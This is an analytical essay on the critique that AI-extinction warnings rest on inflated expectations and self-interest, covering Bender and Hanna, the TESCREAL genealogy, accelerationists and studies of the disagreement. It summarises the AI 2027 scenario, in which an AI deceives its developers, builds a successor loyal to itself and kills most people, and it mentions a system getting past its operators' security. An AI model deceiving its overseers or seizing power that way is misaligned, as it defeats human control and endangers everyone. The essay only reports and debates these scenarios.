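# The criticism that AI-risk warnings rest on an overestimate of AI and on self-serving claims

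## The criticism, the people it is aimed at, and the words they use

Public debate about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) is usually between people who fear it could lead to human extinction and people who expect it to bring abundance and want it built faster. A number of critics, many of them academics, argue that the two sides agree on the most important point, which is that enormously powerful machines will arrive soon. The critics consider this expectation false or badly inflated. They add that it brings money and reputation to those who spread it, and draws attention away from people whom automated systems already harm.

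The best-known version comes from Emily M. Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. In *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a KQED podcast episode from autumn 2025, Bender said that "doomers" and "boosters" both believe AI is a real thing, imminent and inevitable, but that doomers expect it to kill us all while boosters expect it to solve all our problems. She called these "the same position with just a different twist at the end."

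In *The AI Con* (May 2025), Bender and Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for at least five different kinds of automation: software that decides on bail or loans, software that classifies images, recommender systems, transcription and translation tools, and generators of text and pictures such as ChatGPT. Using one name for all of them makes a photo-sharpening tool and a chatbot look like parts of a single growing intelligence. Bender and Hanna deny that there is a single thing that could arrive, so their objection applies to any predicted date.

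The book describes the two camps slightly differently from the interview. In the book's sentence, quoted in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), doomers and boosters are two sides of one coin and share the belief that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous, powerful and "ultimately beneficial, if we play our cards right". This version drops the word "imminent" and adds that AI will be beneficial if handled well. The difference matters for anyone checking the claim, because a person can believe that AI will be powerful without believing that it is close or that nobody can stop it.

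Hanna adds that the two camps are often the same people or move in the same circles. The example in the interview was *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, in one of which humanity dies. Hanna said that its lead author works at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The circles do overlap, but the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly.

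### Four terms and three groups

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence, more loosely called "godlike AI" in popular writing, means a system far better than the best people at almost every intellectual task. Writers do not use the two terms consistently. The socialist author Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), describes AGI as exceeding human capacities in virtually any intellectual domain, which most others would call superintelligence.

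Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that makes better AI, so that each advance helps produce the next. The idea matters because it offers a route from present systems to superintelligence that does not require any human to know how to build it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) traces the idea to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine", and calls it a rhetorical crutch for people who would rather not discuss the engineering.

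The term p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Late in 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking everyone present for their p(doom) and their "p(hope)". Bender and Hanna report that the estimates ranged from 0 to 90 percent. They call the numbers fantasy presented as mathematics, meant to grab headlines and to make the people in the room feel important. They have a point about the mathematical presentation, because there is no record of past extinctions by machine from which to calculate a frequency. A p(doom) therefore expresses how strongly someone believes that AI will cause such a catastrophe. The wide range among well-informed guests suggests that the available evidence does little to constrain that belief, but it does not show that the low estimates are right.

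Safety advocates think that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or extinction, and they want it slowed, regulated or made safe. Critics often call them "doomers". They include academics, campaigners and politicians, as well as employees of the companies that build the systems, whose involvement is one reason critics are suspicious. Some want a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, as Leigh Phillips reports in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Bender's word "inevitable" doesn't describe people who campaign for a ban well, because they evidently think it can be prevented.

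Accelerationists think AI will bring great benefit and that companies should build it as fast as possible. The critics' word "booster" covers them and also ordinary promoters of AI products, including the middle managers who, as Bender told KQED, order their staff to find a use for chatbots because everyone says this is the future.

Present-harms critics think that the harms AI already does deserve the attention now given to imagined future machines. Bender and Hanna hold this view, and their book gives examples. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because a face-recognition search had wrongly matched his driver's licence photo to footage of a thief. In February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, because of another false match, and held her for eleven hours. The person in the footage was not visibly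 pregnant. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, like most people known to have been falsely matched. Bender and Hanna write that for them a kind of doom has already come, which estimates of p(doom) do not include.

*Humanity's Gambit*, an essay by a writer sympathetic to the safety advocates, compares the three groups and finds some merit in each. In the discussion below the essay, the writer attributes much of the hostility between safety advocates and present-harms critics to competition for attention and funding. The writer says the critics feel crowded out by people working on problems the critics consider fictional, and that safety advocates often do think mundane harms are a waste of their time.

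### Older doubts, and the word "criti-hype"

Scepticism of this kind is older than ChatGPT. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued in 2014 that the fear of thinking machines and the reverence for them are part of the same myth, which hides the people whose data the programs depend on. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, told a conference in 2016 that the idea of superintelligence flatters clever people and keeps them from facing the surveillance their own industry has built. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" doesn't describe any one thing a machine could become. In the same year, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that technology executives who imagine a machine consuming the world to achieve a single goal are describing their own companies.

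Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, described how alarm about a technology can help promote it. In a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong", Vinsel coined the word criti-hype for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel's main targets were books and films about social media, such as the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*, and alarmed writing about other new technologies.

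Criti-hype begins when a company tells investors and advertisers that its product does something extraordinary, and a critic accepts the claim as fact and objects to it on moral grounds. Readers then believe that the product works, and they believe it more readily from the company's enemy than from its sales staff. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, repeats an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to Meta's investors. The "ray" is advertising technology supposedly so good at making people buy things that investors are eager to fund it. Critics who warn that Meta controls our minds endorse that sales pitch. They could do Meta real damage by checking whether the advertisements work. But alarmed critics gain from the claim too, since a book about a technology that is remaking humanity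 will outsell one about a technology that doesn't work very well.

The term "criti-hype" was easily extended from social media to AI catastrophe, and Vinsel helped extend it as the guest on a Vice podcast episode, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. The term spread widely in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning of extinction. Seymour's Jacobin essay applied it to that warning, and so did Jones (2026) in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, which defined criti-hype as "hyperbolic self-criticism" that promotes the power of technology.

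By then the meaning had shifted. Vinsel's term described critics, typically outsiders, who had believed a company's claims, while Jones's describes critics who work for the company and are selling. Jones's definition includes a bad motive that Vinsel's did not require, so anyone who applies it to a warning assumes that motive without showing that the speaker has it. Seymour has made both kinds of criticism. On X, as Phillips reports, Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public-relations game. The essay that followed grants that the people giving the warnings mean them, but argues that the danger still becomes a reason to fund the work, because if it is that great, conscientious people had better build the machine before wicked ones do.

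Calling a warning criti-hype does not establish whether it is true. The label assumes that the warning exaggerates, which needs separate evidence. Phillips, who like Seymour writes from the political left, makes this argument and points out that many people who ask for stronger precautions, including independent academics and the governor of the Bank of England, do not sell AI.

### Four claims that can be tested apart

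The criticism usually arrives as a bundle. It contains at least four claims, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

The shared-premise claim is that safety advocates and accelerationists both assume that immensely powerful AI is imminent. This is a claim about beliefs, so checking it means reading what the two camps have written. Even if it is true, their agreement doesn't show whether such AI is imminent. In 1950, supporters and opponents of the hydrogen bomb both assumed that physicists could probably build one, and they were right.

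The overestimate claim is that the assumption is false or far too strong. Tests of AI systems, the record of past forecasts and arguments about the nature of intelligence all bear on it. The claim can concern capability, which is what a system can do when tested, or power, which is what it can bring about in the world given its access, time and resources and the resistance it meets. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) makes an argument about power. He argues that even if a machine were superintelligent and hostile, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every last human being. Bender's complaint about "citations to the future", on KQED, concerns capability. Bender says that sellers of AI excuse present faults by pointing to what later versions will do, and that no one would buy a car that gets 35 miles to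 the gallon on the promise that a later one will get 50. That is sound advice for a customer, but a legislator deciding what to permit over the next ten years has to guess at later models.

The self-interest claim is that warnings serve the money, status or power of those who give them, but critics mean different things by this. Bender and Hanna describe a con that enriches people, though they allow that some of the sellers believe their own marketing. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded Hanna's institute, sees the gain as political. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses company heads of marketing their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. She calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry takes control of the rules that should restrain it. Evidence about motives (what executives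 say in private, what they lobby for) differs from evidence about effects (whether investment or sales rise after a warning). A warning can be correct even if it enriches the person who gives it.

The distraction claim is that talk of future catastrophe takes attention and effort from present harms. It depends on attention being scarce enough that worry about extinction displaces worry about false arrests instead of adding to it. Researchers can use surveys and experiments to examine whether this happens. Safety advocates have long disputed the distraction claim. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) file it under "Something Else Takes Priority" in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey that sorts doubters by their supposed mistakes, and answer that work on AI safety was never an either-or choice.

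Not every critic holds all four. The table below compares Bender and Hanna with Marcus, Newport, Gebru, the philosopher Émile Torres, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Gebru and Torres's joint paper traces the pursuit of AGI to a single bundle of ideologies. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as "normal technology" and objected in 2023 that science-fiction dangers were hiding the real ones.

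| Critics | Shared premise | Overestimate | Self-interest | Distraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bender and Hanna | Yes, the heart of their case | Yes | Yes: profit and self-importance | Yes |
| Gebru and Torres | Yes: common ideological roots | Yes (Gebru) | Yes (Gebru): escape from regulation | Yes (Gebru) |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes: both camps treat AI as unlike earlier technologies | Yes: they expect change over decades | Not a main argument | Yes |
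| Marcus | In part: safety advocates repeated the companies' claim that AGI is near | For the near term only | As an effect, seldom as a motive | Yes |
| Newport | Not a main argument | Yes: nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or whether it is possible | No: takes the warnings as sincere | A different complaint: the chase itself does harm |

Marcus fits the bundle worst. He rejects extinction by 2030 as fantasy, yet he thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. In an earlier essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that society should work much harder on AI safety, and that even ten or twenty years would not be long to prepare. He grants that safety advocates mostly meant well, but he argues that their attempt to slow the industry backfired. By announcing that AGI was close, they gave the industry free publicity, brought in investors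 and persuaded governments that chatbots were vital to national survival. Among their publicity triumphs he lists the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development, which he signed himself.

Newport also differs from Bender and Hanna in accusing Anthropic mainly of recklessness, not salesmanship. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), he takes the company's staff at their word and is appalled that they carry on while saying they may be building something that kills everyone. A day later he wrote that they are in no position to build it. The two posts are consistent, since people can be reckless about a danger that exists only in their own minds.

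Some present-harms critics doubt that hype is the right target. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, an essay on Hagen Blix's website, treats AI as a series of political projects and argues that nearly all of the problems would remain if the exaggeration vanished. An employer can use a mediocre chatbot to cut wages even if nobody believes AI will become godlike.

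## What the two camps have written, and whether they assume the same thing

Safety advocates and accelerationists have both written enough for readers to check the critics' claim that they believe the same things about AI. The critics have a good case that the two camps agree on how powerful AI will become, but a much weaker case that they agree on how soon this will happen, whether AI will have aims of its own, and whether anyone can stop it.

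### The TESCREAL bundle

"The TESCREAL bundle", a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in the journal *First Monday*, makes the fullest historical argument for a common creed. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between the two, Torres said that the acronym began as a way to save space, because they could hardly mention the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom without adding that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the extropian movement, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped to found longtermism.

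Gebru and Torres trace all seven movements back to eugenics. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists the steps in this genealogy by date. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock by influencing who has children. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, soon to be president of the British Eugenics Society, gave the name "transhumanism" to the belief that the human species can transcend itself. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the first organised group of modern transhumanists, the Extropy Institute, in 1988. Its members wanted intelligence and lifespan to grow without limit, and trusted free markets to bring this about. In 1991 an extropian named Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" for someone who expects the Singularity, the moment when self-improving machines overtake humanity.

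The reasoning behind the Singularity is older than the word. In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so recursive self-improvement would follow, which Good called an "intelligence explosion". Both the accelerationists' hope and the safety advocates' fear appear in his conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

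Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had been active among the extropians, founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. In 2009 he started the blog LessWrong, around which rationalism grew as a movement to train people to reason better, with AI as a central concern. Modern cosmism comes from Ben Goertzel, who looked forward in a 2010 manifesto to posthuman minds spreading to the stars and re-engineering space-time. He had co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007. Effective altruism became an organised movement in Oxford in 2011. It aimed to do the most good by explicit calculation and focused at first on global poverty. Longtermists then gave the far future priority over nearly everything else, drawing on Bostrom's 2014 estimate that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people.

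Torres told the Truthdig audience that the bundle contains two schools of thought, accelerationists and doomers. Both, in this account, hope that people will become digital, live forever and colonise space, but they differ "on their probability estimates that AGI is going to kill everybody". Torres therefore attributes a shared hope to the two camps, whereas Emily Bender attributes a shared forecast to them. Someone could easily accept the forecast without sharing the hope. Bernie Sanders, for example, wants to ban superintelligence and is not regarded as a transhumanist.

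Yudkowsky's career is good evidence for Torres's view, because he changed sides without giving up the belief that superintelligence would transform everything. Torres recalls in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that Yudkowsky set up a mailing list in 2001 whose topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". He later grew more anxious, and he is now the best-known doomer.

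The evidence about present-day accelerationists is thinner. Their movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", is younger than the others and has no letter in the acronym, though Torres joked that the acronym might have to get even clunkier to include it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page run by Gebru's institute, DAIR, quotes an article in which Torres writes that effective accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That seems a fair description of e/acc's followers, who hope AI will help spread consciousness through the universe. Ethan Zuckerman writes in Prospect that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has embraced the label "TESCREAList", but this is weak evidence of what Andreessen believes, because people often adopt an opponent's insult to tease.

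Others doubt that the seven movements belong together. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label is informative. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports a complaint from researchers inside and outside AI safety that the label conflates distinct ideas. It also notes that Gebru and Torres themselves treat as uncertain how far AI developers endorse the bundle. The genealogy works best as an account of a few dozen influential people, and doesn't show what a typical engineer, investor or worried voter thinks.

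### How safety advocates helped to start the laboratories

Torres argues in a Salon essay that no group has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who fear it, largely through money and introductions. Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in 2010. Afterwards, at Thiel's mansion, Hassabis asked him to fund a new company, DeepMind, and Thiel gave $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who calls AGI by far the biggest risk of the century, invested in DeepMind a year later. In 2021 he led the $124 million funding round that helped Anthropic get started.

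Some founders of these companies shared the fear. Legg wrote on LessWrong in 2011 that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century", a year after co-founding a company to build it. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He later credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI", though Torres notes that Altman was partly trolling.

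*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) gives much the same account from a different political position. Landau-Taylor regards present-harms critics' worries about bias as a pretext for censoring chatbots. He adds that Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI some months later. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruism, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and received a board seat in return. Leaders of effective altruism let the laboratories recruit at the movement's conferences from 2015 until 2022.

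Landau-Taylor also recalls asking two leading rationalists in 2013, one of them the head of MIRI, whether a campaign to raise awareness of dangerous AI might inspire people to build it. Both said this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh that risk.

This supports Alex Hanna's remark that the two camps move in the same circles, at least for the founders of the leading laboratories. Bender's word "inevitable" also fits these founders. Torres says they build AGI because they believe somebody will eventually do so, and that it had better be somebody careful. People who hold that view can fear AGI and still build it in good conscience. The word doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who wants governments to shut down the large computer farms and to enforce a treaty with airstrikes if necessary.

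Torres also suggests that without the doomers there would probably be no AGI race, which is much harder to establish. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design underlying today's chatbots, in 2017 while working on machine translation, and large technology companies had commercial reasons to fund neural networks regardless of what people on LessWrong thought. Safety advocates may well have brought the race forward by some years, but the episodes Torres describes can't show that it would never have started without them.

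### "AI 2027" and its two endings

*AI 2027*, the scenario Hanna used as an example, is probably the clearest text for the claim that the two camps share a premise. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI agents and puts them to work on AI research. The story branches in the autumn of 2027, when the staff find signs that their newest system is deceiving them.

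In the "race" ending, the company carries on because it fears a Chinese rival. The system designs a successor loyal to itself, gains the trust of the government and the army, and in 2030 kills almost everybody with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company restricts the suspect system, brings in outside researchers and rebuilds its models so that people can read their reasoning. It still reaches superintelligence, but the machines obey a small committee, and most people become rich.

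Superintelligence arrives within a few years in both endings, and a decision by a handful of people determines whether the result is a catastrophe or a paradise. This very closely matches what Bender and Hanna describe. But safety advocates wrote both endings, so while the text shows that some of them share the accelerationists' hopes, it can't show what accelerationists themselves assume.

Hanna's remark that the lead author of *AI 2027* works at OpenAI was about a year and a half out of date by the time of the KQED interview. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, joined the company's governance team in 2022 and left in protest in April 2024, a year before the scenario appeared. He put his shares at risk by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. His leaving in protest counts against reading the scenario as company publicity.

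### Accelerationists who reject part of the premise

Andreessen's June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" is among the most widely read accelerationist texts, and it denies that AI could become a power in its own right. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), Andreessen writes that AI is mathematics and computer code, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". He calls the idea that it will develop a mind of its own and try to kill us a "superstitious handwave". Fortune (2023) reported that around the same time he said AI might be the most powerful piece of technology ever invented, but was still just a "technical development" that responds to prompts and would no more come alive than a toaster would.

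Andreessen expects AI to matter enormously, perhaps enough to decide which country leads the world. His essay has a section on the risk of not pursuing AI with "maximum force and speed", and it names Chinese dominance in AI as the greatest risk of all. But he rejects the part of the premise that the extinction warning depends on, which is that the machine will have aims nobody gave it. In his view, the people who own the software keep all the power.

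Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, disagrees with the safety advocates on other grounds. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview. LeCun accepts that superintelligence will come, but he thinks it will come gradually, with machines about as smart as a cat along the way, so engineers can add guardrails at every stage. He compares this to the turbojet, which became safe through decades of refinement, without anyone first discovering a general principle of jet safety. He thinks the wish to dominate is hardwired into social species, and that nobody has much reason to build it into a machine. If some systems do go rogue, he argues, people can use the good ones against them.

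Andreessen says that AI has no goals, while LeCun wants to build machines that pursue objectives, including obedience to humans. Neither fits Bender's description of boosters very well. LeCun thinks superintelligence is coming but doesn't think it is imminent. Andreessen thinks AI is about to change everything but doesn't believe that machines will become independent.

Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, thinks people like this are the majority on their side. He allows that a handful of true accelerationists may sincerely want silicon-based minds to replace humanity, but argues that most people who dismiss the danger see AI as the latest product of the Silicon Valley hype cycle and feel more cheerful about hype cycles than others do. He calls them "normalizers", and describes most optimists as "superintelligence skeptics". If he is right, much of the opposition to safety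 advocates comes from people who agree with Bender and Hanna on little except what AI will become.

The two camps also want opposite things from governments. Yudkowsky wants them to close the data centres that Andreessen wants them to leave alone. People can share a forecast and still recommend opposite policies, so this disagreement doesn't by itself refute the claim that the camps share a premise. But it does make "the same position" a poor description of their views.

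### Warnings that begin with "if"

Safety advocates often state their warning as a conditional, as in the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That claim could be true even if nobody builds superintelligence for two centuries, or ever. Yglesias gives a milder version, in which powerful technologies can doom us only if we "plow ahead in a totally heedless way". He compares people who ask for AI regulation to people who want rules for power stations, whom nobody calls electricity doomers.

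For most of the movement's history, its members did not predict that superintelligence was near. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the argument respectable, says its case does not depend on a breakthrough being near. In 2020 a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. The optimists did not expect a faster arrival, and Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller placed the Singularity in 2045. There were exceptions, such as Yudkowsky, who once predicted it for 2025, according to Globaia. Even so, in 2015 many people in both camps did not believe superintelligence was imminent.

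The description fits better now. Landau-Taylor wrote in January 2025 that AI doomers generally expected superintelligence within five or ten years, and he thought they had no good grounds for this. He made an exception for the "sharpest" of them, including Yudkowsky, who distrust confident dates but think superintelligence is fairly likely to come soon and that this justifies extreme action. He compared them to the Apostles, who said nobody could know when Christ would return, while ordinary believers expected to live to see it.

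Safety advocates who make the conditional argument still rely partly on the premise. Landau-Taylor says the full argument requires superintelligence to be possible and practical to build, more or less all-powerful by human standards, and hostile by default, though correctable through very difficult engineering. It also requires that current methods can produce superintelligence, with chatbots as a major step on the way. Someone can say only "if they build it, we are in trouble" without the claims about current methods, but anyone who asks governments to act this year has to think those claims are reasonably likely.

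### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the warning depends on the premise. The chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years and causes a catastrophe equals the chance that it arrives in that time multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. The figures below are made up.

| Person | Superintelligence within ten years | Catastrophe if it arrives | Both |
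| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believer | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Moderate | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Accelerationist, as Torres describes them | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |

The believer's high estimate depends mostly on the first column. If the believer adopted only the sceptic's 1 percent there, the risk would fall from 40 percent to 0.5 percent. Adopting only the sceptic's figure in the second column would lower it to 8 percent. This is why the overestimate claim matters so much to the dispute. A critic who could show that superintelligence is very unlikely in the next ten years would remove nearly all of the estimated risk for that period, without having to address whether such a machine would be friendly.

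Sceptics and accelerationists give similarly low estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. Sceptics think powerful AI isn't coming, while accelerationists think it is coming and will be beneficial. A low p(doom) alone therefore doesn't show whether someone accepts the premise that powerful AI is coming.

Even a low estimate of the risk supports some of the warning. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means an expected eight million deaths. Road accidents kill roughly twelve million people in a decade, and governments put considerable money and effort into preventing them. A sceptic with these numbers could consistently support testing, outside inspection and research into control, while finding airstrikes on data centres absurd. The ten-year limit also makes the risk implied by the moderate's views look smaller. A moderate who gives superintelligence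 a 60 percent chance over forty years, and keeps the second figure at 20 percent, would put the risk at 12 percent.

Gebru met a bad version of this reasoning early. She told the Truthdig audience that more than ten years before, an acquaintance back from an effective altruism conference had explained to her why AI came before everything else. The acquaintance argued that even if the probability of a murderous superintelligence had many zeros after the decimal point, so many people will live in the future that preventing it must be the most important thing to do. Gebru thought this ridiculous, and the arithmetic supports her. With Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ future people in the sum, a probability of one in 10⁵⁰ still gives a hundred million expected deaths, so no evidence could lower the estimate enough to change the conclusion. Evidence can change the conclusion if the calculation counts only people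 now alive, because a probability of one in ten billion then gives an expected loss of less than one life.

The multiplication leaves out harm from AI that falls short of superintelligence, such as a mediocre system that helps someone make a weapon. People who worry mainly about such harm do not need the premise.

### Two studies of the disagreement

Two pieces of research have tried to map who believes what. Bristow and colleagues based their essay, first circulated in 2023, on papers, open letters and social media posts rather than a survey. They described each side's stereotypes of the other, then looked for where those stereotypes were wrong. Their two sides are "Ethics", roughly the present-harms critics, and "Alignment", roughly the safety advocates, so accelerationists get little attention.

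Bristow and colleagues conclude that one of the root differences is how likely people think it is that AI will get out of control. Alignment researchers generally think that someone will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while Ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This difference leads to quarrels about urgency, money, and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. But Bristow and colleagues also list many questions that do not divide people by camp, such as whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether AI will soon do most paid work, and how much control anyone has over the direction of the technology. They also identify several other groups, including e/acc, open-source developers, security professionals and regulators.

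They also find considerable agreement between Ethics and Alignment. Both believe that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both support strong regulation and many of the same proposals. Safety advocates are therefore closer to Bender and Hanna than to Andreessen on what to do about the industry. Grouping safety advocates with Andreessen's camp, and setting the critics apart from both, leaves out this agreement.

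Koçak and colleagues used much more data, from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews with scientists and technology executives, between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, and broke it down into conclusions and the premises behind them. The models labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. The researchers then compared each optimistic argument about extinction with each pessimistic one, and found that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs of conclusions were incompatible.

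Koçak and colleagues used the models to look for the root disagreements in each clash, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. The researchers then compared how often each kind of premise was at the root with how often speakers used it at all.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements about extinction | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
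| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests mostly agreed about the present state of AI and that extinction would be bad, but they disagreed about what will happen and why. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, disagreed about whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whether good AIs can contain bad ones, and whether the history of countermeasures is relevant to a disaster that allows no second try. Andreessen and Yudkowsky had a more basic disagreement. Andreessen held that the extinction argument contains no testable claim, while Yudkowsky described the moment to watch for, when a system can deceive its operators and get past their security.

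These percentages don't settle whether the two camps share a premise, because "forecasts" covers both whether superintelligence will come and what it will do afterwards. The study's catalogue of arguments is more useful, and in it the two sides do not assume the same thing. Ten speakers among the optimists argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, while twelve among the pessimists argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would pursue a future with no place for people.

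The study counts as optimistic any conclusion that plays down the danger, so its optimists include both people who think AI is weak and people who think it is strong and friendly, the same mixture Yglesias complained of. The sample is also limited to one host's guests. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but language models later matched and classified the disagreements.

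### Why a shared premise may still be true

Even if every safety advocate and accelerationist believed in imminent superintelligence, they could all be right, as both sides were about the hydrogen bomb. A belief's origins don't make it false either. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", invented the statistical idea of correlation while studying heredity. His aims were ugly, but epidemiologists still use correlation every day. Bristow and colleagues similarly write that a field with objectionable origins can develop in valuable directions, and that the useful work is separating its good ideas from its bad ones. If Gebru and Torres are right about eugenics, that is a reason to examine what AGI enthusiasts value and whom they leave out of their plans, but it has no bearing on how well a machine can write software or design a virus.

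The genealogy weakens an argument sometimes made for the premise, that the friends and enemies of AI independently came to expect superintelligence. If both groups learned the idea from Good, Bostrom and the same mailing lists, their agreement counts for little more than a single opinion. Agreement from people who reached the idea another way should count for more. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, spent decades developing neural networks and for most of that time thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. He changed his mind after seeing what large language models could do, and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger.

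## Arguments about whether AI could ever be that powerful

Many critics think the performances that changed Hinton's mind are misleading, and they doubt on theoretical grounds that AI will become powerful enough to ruin or save the world. Some of their arguments are about what goes on inside a language model, and others are about what intelligence is. According to the most developed argument, AI may become very capable, but capability takes decades to turn into power.

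### Stochastic parrots

Emily Bender's doubts start from a theory of meaning. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, argued that the meaning of a sentence is a relation between its words and something outside language, chiefly what the speaker intends to communicate. A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text, so its training data contains only words. Bender and Koller concluded that it has no way to learn what the words mean.

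Bender and Koller illustrated the point with an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be no help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

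The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. "Stochastic" means involving chance. The phrase describes a system that strings words together based on how they combined in its training text, without reference to meaning. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Alex Hanna call ChatGPT "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete".

Even if a language model understands nothing, it may still be able to do things that normally take understanding. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, illustrates this. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to answer questions written in Chinese, so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that following rules isn't understanding. But the man's answers are still perfect, so if Searle is right, a system could understand nothing and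 still give flawless advice on making a virus. In the octopus thought experiment, by contrast, the octopus fails at something, so researchers can check whether language models fail in the same way.

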